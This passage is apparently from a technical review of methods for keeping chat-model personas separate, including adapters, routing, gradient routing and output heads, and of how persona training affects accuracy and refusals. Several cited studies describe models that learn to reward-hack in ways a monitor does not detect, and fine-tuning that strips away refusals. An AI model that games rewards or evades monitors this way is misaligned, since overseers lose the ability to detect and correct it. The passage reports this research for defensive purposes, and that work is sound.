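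Another option is to share one of the two LoRA matrices. Several systems share $A$, because the $A$ matrices from adapters trained on different tasks were very similar. Ban and Ji found that they were similar because they had started from the same random numbers (*Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, 2025). With different starting numbers, the matrices had little in common even after training on the same task. Training barely changed $A$, and most of what the adapters learned was stored in $B$.

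Ban and Ji therefore recommend sharing $B$. In one test, they trained eight copies of a model, each on a different language task, and regularly averaged the shared matrix across the copies. They then tested every copy on all eight tasks. The average score was 66.3 when the copies shared $B$ and 44.3 when they shared $A$, so sharing $B$ passed on far more of what each copy learned to the others.

That is useful for skills but not for verbal tics, so a company that wants to keep manners apart should probably do the opposite and give each persona its own $B$. Ban and Ji found more gradient conflicts when the adapters trained a shared $A$, but if $A$ barely changes in training, the company could freeze it at its random starting values. Then nothing one persona learned could reach another through $A$, and each persona would need only 65,536 new weights for the matrix in the earlier example. However,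 every persona would have to work from the same 16 numbers, and no one has tested whether that is enough for seven distinct manners.

### Merging adapters and distilling specialists

Adapters keep personas separate only until they are combined. Shen and colleagues combine them for users who may want two personas at once, such as warm and concise. Their formula also includes the adapters for the opposite personas, impersonal and thorough. Each chosen adapter gets a weight of $\tfrac14 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ and its opposite gets $\tfrac14 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. With $\lambda = 1$ for both pairs, the warm and concise adapters get 0.75 each and their opposites get −0.25 each.

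Combining adapters this way improved the fit to users' preferences for selected pairs, as judged by another model. But it also makes interference possible again. If the company retrains the impersonal adapter, the warm and concise answers will change too, even for a user who has never chosen the impersonal persona.

Careless merging adds another problem. Adding two adapters' $A$ matrices and their $B$ matrices separately gives

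$$(B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1.$$

The last two terms each combine a matrix from one adapter with a matrix from the other, and these matrices were never trained together. Shen and colleagues avoid these terms by placing the matrices side by side, which gives exactly $B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$ but doubles the rank.

Even an exact sum of adapters can behave unexpectedly, because the rest of the network doesn't respond to it in proportion. When Chen and Pan mixed the two saved adapters nearest to a requested level of Feeling in simple proportions, the results missed that level by 10.02 points on average, compared with 4.95 for their learned mixes. Blending also did worse in Neeko, where a new character made from existing blocks scored 4.27 for manner of speaking, compared with 4.83 for one with a trained block.

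Independently trained adapters often change the network in overlapping ways. In *LILAC* (2026), a paper on image generators, adapters for different subjects overlapped 5.3 times as much as random ones would. Its method avoids the problem by activating only one adapter at a time. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) reports a more favorable result for merging. It selects 20 adapters for each input to a language model, and only about 16% of the selected pairs pushed the network's signals in opposing directions. The paper concludes that destructive interference is not a dominant effect. That is reassuring for skills, but a verbal tic can spread even when adapters don't oppose each other. If two adapters each make mentions of goblins slightly more likely, their sum would produce more mentions than either alone.

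A company can also train separate models and then distil them into one by training a single model to imitate all their answers, as Microsoft AI did with the three specialists behind MAI-Thinking-1. The specialists could not interfere with one another during training because each had its own weights. The final model has only one set of weights, so training the specialists separately no longer protects against interference.

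Distillation lets the company inspect what each specialist learned before it reaches the shared weights. For science, coding and tool use, Microsoft AI collected correct answers from several stages of each specialist's training and removed only those with badly degraded reasoning. It screened the helpfulness and safety specialist's answers more strictly, using AI judges and simple rules to check style and structure and to look for known defects. A similar screen could keep a Nerdy specialist's habit of mentioning goblins out of the final model, but only if someone had already listed that habit as a defect.

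## Separate parameters by routing and by output heads

When each persona has its own adapter, the system has to choose which adapter to run. Routing makes that choice. A routed layer holds several sets of weights, called experts, and a gate sets how much each one contributes:

$$h' = h + \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, E_i(h), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i = 1.$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input vector, $E_i$ is expert $i$ and $g_i$ is its gate weight. The experts can be adapters on a frozen base or part of the base itself. Many large language models are already mixtures of experts, in which a gate picks only a few experts to run for each token.

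### Fixed rules and learned gates

The simplest gate is a fixed rule that sets $g_k = 1$ and every other gate weight to zero when the user has picked preset $k$. This amounts to one adapter per persona, with the same exact separation. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) proves a general version for mixtures of experts. An expert gets a gradient only from the tokens routed to it, so training on French leaves an expert unchanged if no French token reaches it. The proof covers only the experts, and the personas still share the attention layers and the rest of the model.

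A learned gate computes its weights from the text, typically as $g = \mathrm{softmax}(Gh)$, where $G$ is a trained matrix. It can therefore respond when a user asks for wry humour without opening the menu. In Neeko, a role-play system by Yu and colleagues, the gate compares the prompt with a stored embedding for each character. But training may give two personas nearly the same gate weights, in which case they share experts no matter how many the model has.

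The gate's weights are also shared. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), hazardous text updates only the experts set aside for it and general text updates only the original experts, but both update the gates. In a persona system built this way, training Nerdy could change the gates so that they send Professional's tokens to a different expert, even if no expert changed.

Developers also tend to train gates to use all the experts about equally, which discourages experts from specialising, as Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) point out in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*. This would be a problem for a preset menu if some presets had much less training data than others. For example, Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. If the training data had the same proportions and the gate spread it evenly over seven experts,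 each expert would get 14.3% of the data. Even if all of Nerdy's data went to one expert, more than 80% of that expert's data would come from other personas. A company could avoid this by giving every preset an equal share of the training data.

Another precaution is to train the experts first and the gate afterwards. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) trains a separate adapter as the expert for each reasoning dataset, freezes these adapters, and then trains a gate that picks exactly one for each input. The gate can still pick the wrong expert, but training the gate can't blend the experts. The second stage also trains an adapter in the attention layers, and that adapter could cause interference if every input uses it.

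### What an 80/20 split does

A gate that mostly separates two personas protects them less than one might expect. Suppose expert $i$ adds $e_i$ to the log-odds of mentioning a goblin, so that persona $k$ has

$$z_k = g_{k1} e_1 + g_{k2} e_2 .$$

Nerdy puts 80% of its gate weight on expert 1 and 20% on expert 2, and Professional does the reverse. A plain gradient step for Nerdy moves $e_1$ in proportion to 0.8 and $e_2$ in proportion to 0.2. The two personas' log-odds then rise in proportion to

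$$\Delta z_{\text{Nerdy}} \propto 0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68, \qquad \Delta z_{\text{Prof}} \propto 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32 .$$

Professional therefore gets 47% of Nerdy's increase. Half of that comes from the small change to Professional's main expert, and half from the large change to an expert Professional uses little. In general, the spillover is proportional to the inner product of the two personas' gate weights. Throughout the table below, one persona's split is the reverse of the other's.

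| Split | Rise for Nerdy | Rise for Professional | Professional's rise as a share of Nerdy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 80/20 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 47% |
| 95/5 | 0.905 | 0.095 | 10% |
| 99/1 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 2% |
| 100/0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 80/20 result still holds on average if the gate picks one expert per token at random in those proportions. A real gate sends particular tokens to particular experts, so the spillover would depend on which expert it picks for the tokens just before a goblin metaphor.

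Adam makes this worse because its first step is the same size for both experts, so Professional's log-odds rise as much as Nerdy's. Only a gate weight of exactly zero prevents this. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) had to modify Adam because they wanted to update two adapters at different strengths, and Adam's rescaling would have cancelled the difference.

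### Competition inside an expert

In *Routing Is Not Enough*, Chowdhury, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) tested whether learned routing keeps two kinds of training data from harming each other. They attached LoRA adapters to the experts of two small mixture-of-experts models and trained them on Python code, either alone or mixed with biomedical text. In the Phi model, the gate sent the two kinds of data to almost completely separate experts. Only about 5.6% of the experts that processed either kind processed both.

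The table gives perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on new code, so lower is better. Besides ordinary LoRA, Chowdhury and colleagues tried a method that increases an adapter's rank during training. They also tried their own method, SpawnLoRA, which adds small gated adapters inside an expert when the losses on the two kinds of text stay far apart.

| Model and method | Code only | 20% biomedical | 50% biomedical |
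|---|---|---|---|
| Phi, ordinary LoRA | 392 | 613 | 1,075 |
| Phi, growing rank | 506 | 837 | 1,634 |
| Phi, SpawnLoRA | 426 | 618 | 1,040 |
| OLMoE, ordinary LoRA | 50.5 | 61.2 | 110.1 |
| OLMoE, growing rank | 58.8 | 67.1 | 125.4 |
| OLMoE, SpawnLoRA | 47.5 | 42.6 | 80.5 |

Under ordinary LoRA, code was much worse with biomedical text, despite the routing. SpawnLoRA clearly helped in OLMoE, but in Phi its scores were within the variation between runs of ordinary LoRA. Its advantage doesn't seem to come from having more weights. In single OLMoE runs with maths in place of biomedical text, SpawnLoRA removed 44% to 83% of the harm, while an ordinary adapter with about as many weights removed 2% to 6%.

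The paper's explanation is less convincing. The gradients for code and biomedical text were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.002. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the two domains compete for the few directions a low-rank adapter has. But when two gradients are perpendicular, a small step along one barely changes the other loss, so any harm would have to build up over many steps.

Some of the harm also came from training on less code. In OLMoE, training on all the code gave a perplexity of 28.5. Training on half of it for half as long gave 35.4, and adding maths to that half gave 40.5. So more than half of the increase from 28.5 to 40.5 would have happened without any maths.

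Presets would probably be harder for a gate to separate than subjects. Python and medical abstracts contain very different tokens, but a Professional answer and a Quirky answer to the same question share many tokens. This is a guess, because the study tested only subjects.

### Gates over traits and roles

*P-Tailor* (Dan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a gate to weight experts by personality setting. It adds 16 LoRA experts to Llama 2 7B and trains them on dialogues showing a high or low level of each of the Big Five personality traits, ten settings in all. The gate's only input is the setting the user has selected. Without further constraint, the gate gave different settings similar weights, which is the failure that a learned gate risks. Dan and colleagues therefore penalized the inner products between the settings' gate weights, which also determine spillover in the two-expert example.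 The gate then gave each setting a main expert and used the others for support.

Each system's score was the gap between its high and low settings on a personality questionnaire, with a maximum of 4. A single adapter with a prompt for each setting scored 3.22, and a separate adapter for each setting scored 3.28. The routed experts scored 3.55 without the penalty and 3.72 with it. Partial sharing therefore beat complete separation, perhaps because training on one setting helps the model learn the others.

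Dan and colleagues also report that the score fell to −0.02 when they gave all the experts equal weight and switched settings by prompt. They attribute the difference to the gate. But 16 equally weighted experts of rank 16 add up to one adapter of rank 256 at a sixteenth of the strength, so the score may have fallen only because the adapter was too weak.

Experts can also specialise in preferences without a penalty. Islam and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models to follow system prompts that described a group's preferences, such as formal style or expert knowledge. They trained the gates first and then only the most-used experts. In a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, they found 157 internal features specific to the trained version and matched each one to the expert most associated with it in each layer. These experts overlapped little between features, scoring 0.94 on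 a scale where 1 means no overlap.

That score is less impressive than it sounds, because the model has 128 experts per layer and picking one at random for each feature would score about 0.99. A feature's tokens also didn't all go to its favoured expert. In the paper's leading example, a feature that tracks how much the audience knows, the favoured expert got 52% of the tokens. Boosting the matched experts in the untrained model brought its predictions closer to the trained model's than boosting random experts did, so the link between features and experts is real, but it falls well short of separation.

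Other systems route between directions in the network's signals and have no separate expert weights. Wang, Zhang and Chu (2026), in *FOCUS*, extracted a "persona vector" $q_k$ for each of four experts (general, financial, legal and medical) and trained a gate to blend them:

$$h_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + h_{\text{ffn}} + \gamma \sum_k \alpha_k q_k, \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{MLP}(h_{\text{ffn}})\big).$$

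Here $h_{\text{ffn}}$ is the output of the layer's feed-forward part, MLP is a small network, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. In the first stage of training, a penalty pushed the gate towards the one vector that matched the question's subject. The second stage dropped the penalty and added questions that spanned two subjects. On medical ethics questions, a Qwen model scored 73.2% before training, 79.8% after ordinary SFT and 81.6% with FOCUS. On professional medicine, the scores were 77.9%, 75.6% and 79.0%.

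The aim was to stop, for example, a bold financial persona from affecting medical answers. The method removes from each subject's vector the part it shares with the general expert, but it doesn't make the subjects' vectors perpendicular to one another. Two vectors can both be perpendicular to a third and still point almost the same way. The subjects also share all the later layers.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Minds*, blend roles such as mathematician, teacher and sceptic in a similar way. The model stays frozen while a gate learns to pick a few role vectors for each question and add their mixture to the network's activations. Across five tests of knowledge and reasoning, this raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 65.9 to 69.3, matching the best system of several cooperating agents. The method wasn't meant to keep roles apart, and in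 the first stage of training each question updates one randomly chosen vector, so every role learns from every kind of question.

These four systems were tested on how well a model shows a trait, follows a preference or answers questions. None of the tests retrained one persona and then scored the others again. Chowdhury and colleagues did measure how training on one thing changed another, but not for personas.

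### Gradient routing

Ordinary routing decides which weights produce an answer. Gradient routing decides which weights learn from it. For a training example from persona $k$, each weight $\theta_j$ has a mask $m_j(k)$, usually 0 or 1, and the update becomes

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(k)\, \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, placing the masks inside the backward pass that computes the gradients. In one experiment, a small network moved around a grid towards either a diamond or a ghost, and had one expert for each. The researchers wanted it to seek diamonds, but could only sometimes see which it had reached. When they could, they let only the matching expert learn. With 5% of the squares visible, the diamond expert did about as well as other methods with six times as many.

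Cloud and colleagues also found that a region trained on a few labelled examples attracts related learning that nobody labelled. They confined learning about the word "California" to one dimension of a language model's signals, and Oregon, Texas and Sacramento became associated with that dimension too. They call this absorption and attribute it to the region already helping to predict related text, which leaves the rest of the network less to learn.

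Absorption happens only if the region is active when the model trains on unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with a fixed rule that sent stories about forests to one expert and all other stories to another. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, the unlabelled ones trained the other expert, and removing the forest expert no longer removed the model's skill with forest stories.

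This matters for presets because a company may store a Nerdy answer under the default prompt. A fixed rule would then train the default's weights on that answer. With gradient routing, the company could keep Nerdy's module on whenever it was unsure which preset an answer came from, and the module might absorb the goblin references.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much learning leaks out of the part of a network reserved for it. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and reserved a small part of the network for Spanish. Labelled Spanish updated only that part, which was switched off for some of the English training. When a fifth of the Spanish had no label, the rest of the network learned as much Spanish from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leak of about 0.7%. The leak shrank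 as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. In a separate test on Wikipedia, the method slowed learning of general knowledge by about 5% to 6%.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several modules and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Each module held knowledge of one risky subject, such as virology. With all four modules switched on, the model did as well on virology as with the virology module alone, whereas adding four LoRA adapters together lowered performance on every subject. The method starts at pretraining, and Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant, which a company would need to do before using the method for presets.

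Companies create personas after that first training, and Ward and colleagues apply gradient routing at this later stage. They put two adapters on a frozen model and run a monitor that flags unwanted behaviour during RL. Flagged answers update only the second adapter, at double strength, while other answers update both. After training, they delete the second adapter.

In one small test, Ward and colleagues trained a 135-million-parameter model with a reward that encouraged something very like a verbal tic. The model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and got extra points for the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor flagged all of them except "indeed". When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" all the time. A filter on creature words could fail the same way if the reward still favoured whimsy. Across six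 small tests, including this one, gradient routing left less of the unwanted behaviour than any other method they tried, although here it also included some training with the penalty.

In a larger test, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code and could cheat in three ways, only one of which the monitor detected. When training penalized detected cheating, the model switched to another kind and used it in about 26% of answers. With two adapters but no routing, it still cheated in about 22% of answers after one adapter was deleted. With routing, the rate fell to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

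For presets, the company would keep the second adapter and load it only for Nerdy. Nobody seems to have tried this. Answers that the company labels as Nerdy's couldn't change the default, but default training would still change the weights that Nerdy builds on. Some of what Nerdy's adapter learns may also be useful elsewhere. Ward and colleagues list this as a failure of their method, because deleting the second adapter can delete part of a wanted skill.

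### Output heads on a shared trunk

A network can also divide at the end. A shared body of layers, the trunk, turns the text into a list of features $f_\theta(x)$, and each persona has its own final layer, or head, which turns those features into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_k = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_k f_\theta(x)\big).$$

Training persona $k$ leaves every other head alone. The trunk is another matter. If $y$ is the correct next token, written as a list with a 1 in its place and zeros elsewhere, the chain rule gives

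$$\nabla_\theta L_k = \left(\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} W_k^\top\,(p_k - y).$$

This is zero only in special cases, such as when the prediction is already perfect. Training one persona therefore changes the trunk, which alters the features that every other persona's head receives.

A small example shows how training one persona can change another through a shared trunk, even when each has its own output head. Let the trunk produce a single feature $f$, and let the log-odds of a goblin be $w_N f$ under Nerdy and $w_D f$ under the default, with $f$, $w_N$ and $w_D$ all equal to 1. If the feature can change as freely as the head, a plain gradient step to make goblins more likely under Nerdy raises both $w_N$ and $f$ by $\eta$. Nerdy's log-odds rise by about $2\eta$ and the default's by $\eta$. If $w_D$ were −1, the same step would make goblins rarer under the default.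 The default's head could learn to undo the change only if the default were also being trained.

Freezing the trunk prevents this interference, because each persona's training then changes only its own head. But a head can only recombine features that the trunk already computes, which may be enough to favour certain words but not to change how an answer develops. Heads are also large. With 4,096 features and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each has about 524 million weights.

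Much of the experience with shared trunks comes from recommender systems, which often predict several things about one user, such as whether she will click on a video and how long she will watch it. A common early design gave each prediction its own head on a shared trunk. In 2018, Ma and co-authors at Google found that this design did worse as the tasks became less related, and that shared experts with a separate gate for each task worked better in those cases. In 2020, Tang and co-authors at Tencent found that improving one prediction in their video recommender often made another worse, which they described as a seesaw effect. They got better results by reserving some experts for each task and sharing the rest.

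The seesaw may also affect presets, since separate gates and heads didn't eliminate it while the experts stayed shared. But presets have less need to share weights. A recommender needs all its predictions for the same user at once, so sharing the trunk saves a lot of computation. A chat product runs one preset at a time, so it can give each preset separate weights in every layer. That may be why researchers have put personas into adapters and prompts. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to give each persona of a language model its own output head and then test whether training one persona changes the others.

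### Separate rewards and value estimates

In RL, a company can also divide the scoring. It might give its reward model one head per preset, so that Quirky's answers get a score for quirkiness and Professional's get a score for polish. With a reward $r_k$ for each persona, the update still follows

$$\sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{E}\big[r_k(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c_k)\big],$$

which has many rewards and one $\theta$. Separate rewards can keep one persona's taste out of another's scores, but the model that answers remains shared. OpenAI's reward for nerdiness was already separate in this way, and the goblins still spread.

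Reward heads on a shared trunk have the same weakness as a single shared reward model. Refitting the Quirky head can change Professional's scores unless the company freezes the trunk. Ward and colleagues cite two earlier methods that split a reward model by the quality being scored. Safe RLHF scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and ODIN isolates the preference for long answers. Neither splits the scores by persona, and no test from 2025 or 2026 appears to do so and measure the effect on the other personas.

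Some RL methods also train a value head, which predicts the reward that an answer to a given prompt will probably get. Training subtracts this prediction $b$ from the actual reward, so that it reinforces answers that do better than expected. A shared value head might expect too little from Quirky and too much from Professional, but that doesn't bias the average update. For any prediction that depends only on the question and the system prompt,

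$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[b(x, c_k)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c_k)\big] = b(x, c_k)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c_k) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. A value head for each persona could therefore make training less noisy without making the personas any more separate. If the value head sits on the answering model's own trunk, its training also changes the features that every persona uses. The RL method that Ward and colleagues use has no value head. It compares each answer with the average reward for other answers to the same prompt, which gives every persona its own baseline without any added weights.

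## What separation costs in shared skills and safety

A company that stops its personas from affecting one another also stops them from sharing useful skills and safety training. If it teaches a model to solve chess puzzles or refuse a new kind of scam, every preset should benefit. OpenAI's promise that a preset changes neither ChatGPT's abilities nor its safety rules depends on this sharing. Ideally, the personas would share everything except manner, but that only works if a skill doesn't depend on the manner in which the model learned it.

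### Skills learned in one manner and used in another

An informal experiment tested this on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, using three tasks that were largely new to it. The first was chess puzzles, and the second was questions about events in 2024. The third used two tables, one matching symbols to numbers and the other matching numbers to colours. Given two symbols, the model had to look up their numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger and name the colour that matched the difference, but the instructions never mentioned subtraction.

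Each training run paired two tasks with opposite manners. For example, the model learned to answer the colour puzzle in bold and the questions about 2024 in plain text. The researchers then asked for each task in the other manner. If $a_{\text{same}}$ is the accuracy in the trained manner and $a_{\text{swap}}$ the accuracy in the other, one way to write the performance gap is

$$G = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{swap}}}{a_{\text{same}}}.$$

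A gap of 0 means the skill carried over completely, and a gap of 1 means the model can't do the task at all in the other manner.

Switching between bold and plain text, or between hedged and confident answers, made almost no difference on the two simpler tasks, but removing step-by-step reasoning did make a difference. When the model had learned to answer questions about 2024 by reasoning step by step, the gap for answers without reasoning grew steadily during training, even though such questions hardly need reasoning. The model had apparently come to rely on writing out the steps.

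Chess showed a substantial gap even for bold text and hedging. After about 5,000 training steps, the model began to play worse in the untrained manner (negative transfer). Harder skills may be more tied to the manner in which they are trained, but chess also required longer answers, which may explain the result instead.

The model sometimes tied a manner to the task instead of the prompt. In some runs it ended up never using the other manner, even when asked. The researchers dropped results once fewer than half of the answers followed the request, which left almost no results for reasoning on chess. Teaching the model beforehand to link each manner with a named character did not help. All the training was SFT, so the results may not hold for RL, which companies often use to teach difficult skills.

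This is fairly good news for most presets, since they differ mainly in tone. The Efficient preset is more at risk, because OpenAI describes it as giving the direct answer first and the reasoning afterwards. A model that reasons before its visible answer should avoid the problem, if the preset doesn't change that reasoning.

Inoculation prompting can suppress a wanted skill along with the unwanted trait. According to *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, rephrasing the prompt during training helped the wanted trait carry over but also brought back more of the unwanted one.

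Riché and colleagues tried to separate a wanted trait from an unwanted one with a temporary adapter. They trained it on the unwanted trait, froze it, and attached it while a second adapter learned from data that showed both traits. Then they discarded the first adapter. In one test, all of the second adapter's training answers were in French written in a cipher. It learned French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it had never seen an ordinary French word. A company might attach Nerdy's adapter while teaching a skill from Nerdy answers, then keep only the skill. However, across nine tests, the versions that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly usually kept less of the wanted one.

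### What warmth does to accuracy

A persona can have a skill and still use it badly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten answers and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Error rates rose by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when users stated a false belief and 11.9 points when they said they were sad.

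Three of the models were also fine-tuned on cold rewrites of the same answers, and their accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the errors. Asking for warmth in a system prompt also caused errors, but fewer of them and less consistently.

Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Scores for broad knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on knowledge. A company that ran only these tests on its Friendly preset could wrongly conclude that the preset had kept all its abilities.

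Four of the five models used LoRA adapters. A separate adapter would therefore keep a warm persona's errors out of Professional but not prevent them in the warm persona itself. These results don't measure the accuracy of ChatGPT's Friendly preset, since OpenAI may train it differently.

### What persona training does to refusals

The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Cheung and Yang (2026) got less reassuring results in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They trained adapters for four models on different kinds of emotional conversation, then gave each model 300 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of answers they counted as harmful.

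| Training data | Qwen | Mistral | SmolLM3 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 59.7 | 36.7 | 94.3 |
| Everyday empathetic conversations | 75.0 | 88.3 | 59.0 | 89.7 |
| Emotional support conversations | 55.3 | 44.3 | 41.0 | 84.7 |
| Conversations with disagreeable users | 36.0 | 43.3 | 34.3 | 51.3 |

The result depended heavily on the choice of data. In a second test, Cheung and Yang rewrote one set of conversations in two ways. The version that made only the assistant warmer raised the rate in two of the four models. The version that made the users disagreeable and the assistant warm but calming lowered the rate in all four, and these models' answers still scored as warmer than the original models'.

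The exact figures are doubtful because the scoring counted any answer as harmful unless it contained one of about 30 refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry". A model trained on short sympathetic replies might give no harmful help without using any of these phrases. Cheung and Yang also trained with a learning rate 20 times that of Ibrahim and colleagues, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Training a model to play specific characters can weaken refusals much more. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, trained 95 copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on one character. On average, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98.5% to 74.8%. The copy trained as the horror villain Freddy Krueger refused only 23.5%, while the copy trained as Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%. Cynical is a less extreme persona than Freddy Krueger, but these results are a reason to test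 Cynical before Professional.

To restore refusals, Zhao, Hu and colleagues added a KL penalty on the training examples that seemed riskiest for each character. In a test with ten characters, the average refusal rate over three sets of requests was 95.1% before training, 73.0% after ordinary training and 87.1% with the penalty, which did not make the characters less convincing. A penalty on randomly chosen examples raised the rate to 82.9%, about 70% of the gain from the targeted penalty, but slightly weakened the characters.

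*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows that training on mathematics, sentiment or code can weaken a model's refusals, even without a persona. Freezing the base model doesn't prevent this, because the base and the adapter produce the answers together. According to *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026), an adapter trained on a specialist subject without safety examples can leave the combined model without refusals.

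*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points out that an average can hide failures on particular requests as well as under particular prompts. If the average loss on safe answers rises by 0.05, for example, the loss could have risen by 1 on 5% of the requests and stayed the same on the rest. The safe answers to those 5% would then be 37% as likely as before.

### Safety rules under an opposing reward

RL can also reward a persona for breaking a rule the model has already learned. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution, with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming a test. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalised it for answering harmful requests stated plainly.

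Character training slowed the damage but did not prevent it. After 60 steps, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of the rewritten requests, compared with 82% for a model without that training. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal. Continuing to reward models for following the constitution on other prompts held the rate to 65%. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm learned to misbehave about as slowly, so that rule doesn't explain the delay.

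In the model without character training, harmful answers to plain requests barely increased. Training can therefore remove a safety rule in one context and leave it almost intact in another. If a preset's prompt had the same effect as the mathematical wording, tests of the default persona would not reveal that the preset had lost the rule.

In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. They mixed in conversational questions, some about not gaming a metric, and rewarded answers that followed the constitution. The models cheated on new coding tasks as often as models trained without those questions. But some of the character remained, since character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model on text tasks unlike the coding ones.

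The experiment used one fairly small model and deliberately perverse rewards. A reward for sarcasm would oppose safety training much less directly. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found character training more durable because the rewards applied afterward did not oppose it.

### How far a safety fix reaches

If every persona has its own adapter, a fix trained into Cynical's adapter doesn't change the other personas. A fix to the base model can change them all, but perhaps not equally. Each adapter affects how much a change to the base weights alters an answer, so a fix that makes the default persona refuse may have a weaker or stronger effect on Cynical.

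A fix that carries over fully to a preset can still leave it less safe than the default. Suppose the default complies with 1% of harmful requests, and Cynical's adapter adds 3 to the log-odds of complying, so Cynical complies with 17%. If a fix lowers both log-odds by 2, the default's rate falls to 0.14% and Cynical's to 2.7%.

A company could then repair Cynical's adapter directly. *CSULoRA* (2026) does this after training by weakening parts of an adapter's update according to how they overlap with the model's safety alignment. But the company would have to repair and retest each adapter separately.

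### Storage, serving and upkeep

Adapters need little storage beyond the shared base, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes. A rank-64 adapter takes 0.34 GB in *Scute* (2026), so six would take about 2 GB, and the default persona would run on the base alone. The same system served 1,024 customers from one graphics card with smaller kinds of adapter that take a few megabytes each.

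Speed is a bigger problem, because a server has to apply different adapters to requests it handles together. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work by dropping the adapter partway through an answer and finishing with the base model. The system handled up to 3.02 times as many requests as a standard one, with an average relative loss in task accuracy of 2.89%. This is risky for presets, because an answer that starts in the Quirky persona might end in the default one.

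Mixing adapters of different ranks on a shared server also slows it. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports using up to 50% fewer chips by placing adapters according to their rank and demand. A company with only six adapters could avoid this slowdown by giving them all the same rank.

Another option is to cut a smaller model out of the original for each persona. *Persona-Pruner* (Kim, Tack and colleagues, 2026) freezes the weights and learns which units in the feed-forward layers a persona needs. The resulting drop in role-playing quality was up to 93.8% smaller than with the best competing method. The smaller models' general skills were comparable to those of other pruned models, but may be weaker than the full model's. That may be enough for a character in a game, but a ChatGPT preset has to keep the full model's skills.

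Upkeep probably costs more than storage. When a company replaces the base model, it may have to retrain all six adapters. It also has to test every preset for accuracy and refusals, including with users who are upset or mistaken. Prompted presets need these tests too, but rewriting a prompt is much faster than retraining an adapter.

### The approaches compared

In the table, "prompts alone" means that the company does no training for individual personas. The other rows all involve such training.

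| Approach | What stays shared | Remaining interference | Do skills and safety fixes carry over? | Storage and serving | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts alone | All weights | None from persona training | Mostly, but a prompt can weaken accuracy or refusals | One model, plus a prompt with each request | Strong on interference, moderate on carry-over |
| Regularized shared training | All weights | Small average leaks, and possibly larger ones under untested prompts | Skills may; safety fixes need updated reference answers | One model, with more training | Moderate: direct tests on small models, but none on a full menu |
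| One adapter per persona | The frozen base | None through the adapters, but some through reused answers or a shared reward model | From the base, perhaps at reduced strength; not from one adapter to another | One base and small adapters, with slower serving | Strong on separation, moderate on safety loss, weak on how far fixes reach |
| Learned routing | The gate, other shared layers and often some experts | Through any shared part that training changes | Partly, depending on which experts the personas share | All experts in memory, but often only a few running | Weak for personas |
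| Separate heads | The trunk | Through the trunk, unless the company freezes it | From the trunk, but not from one head to another | About 524 million weights per head in the earlier example | Very weak for personas |

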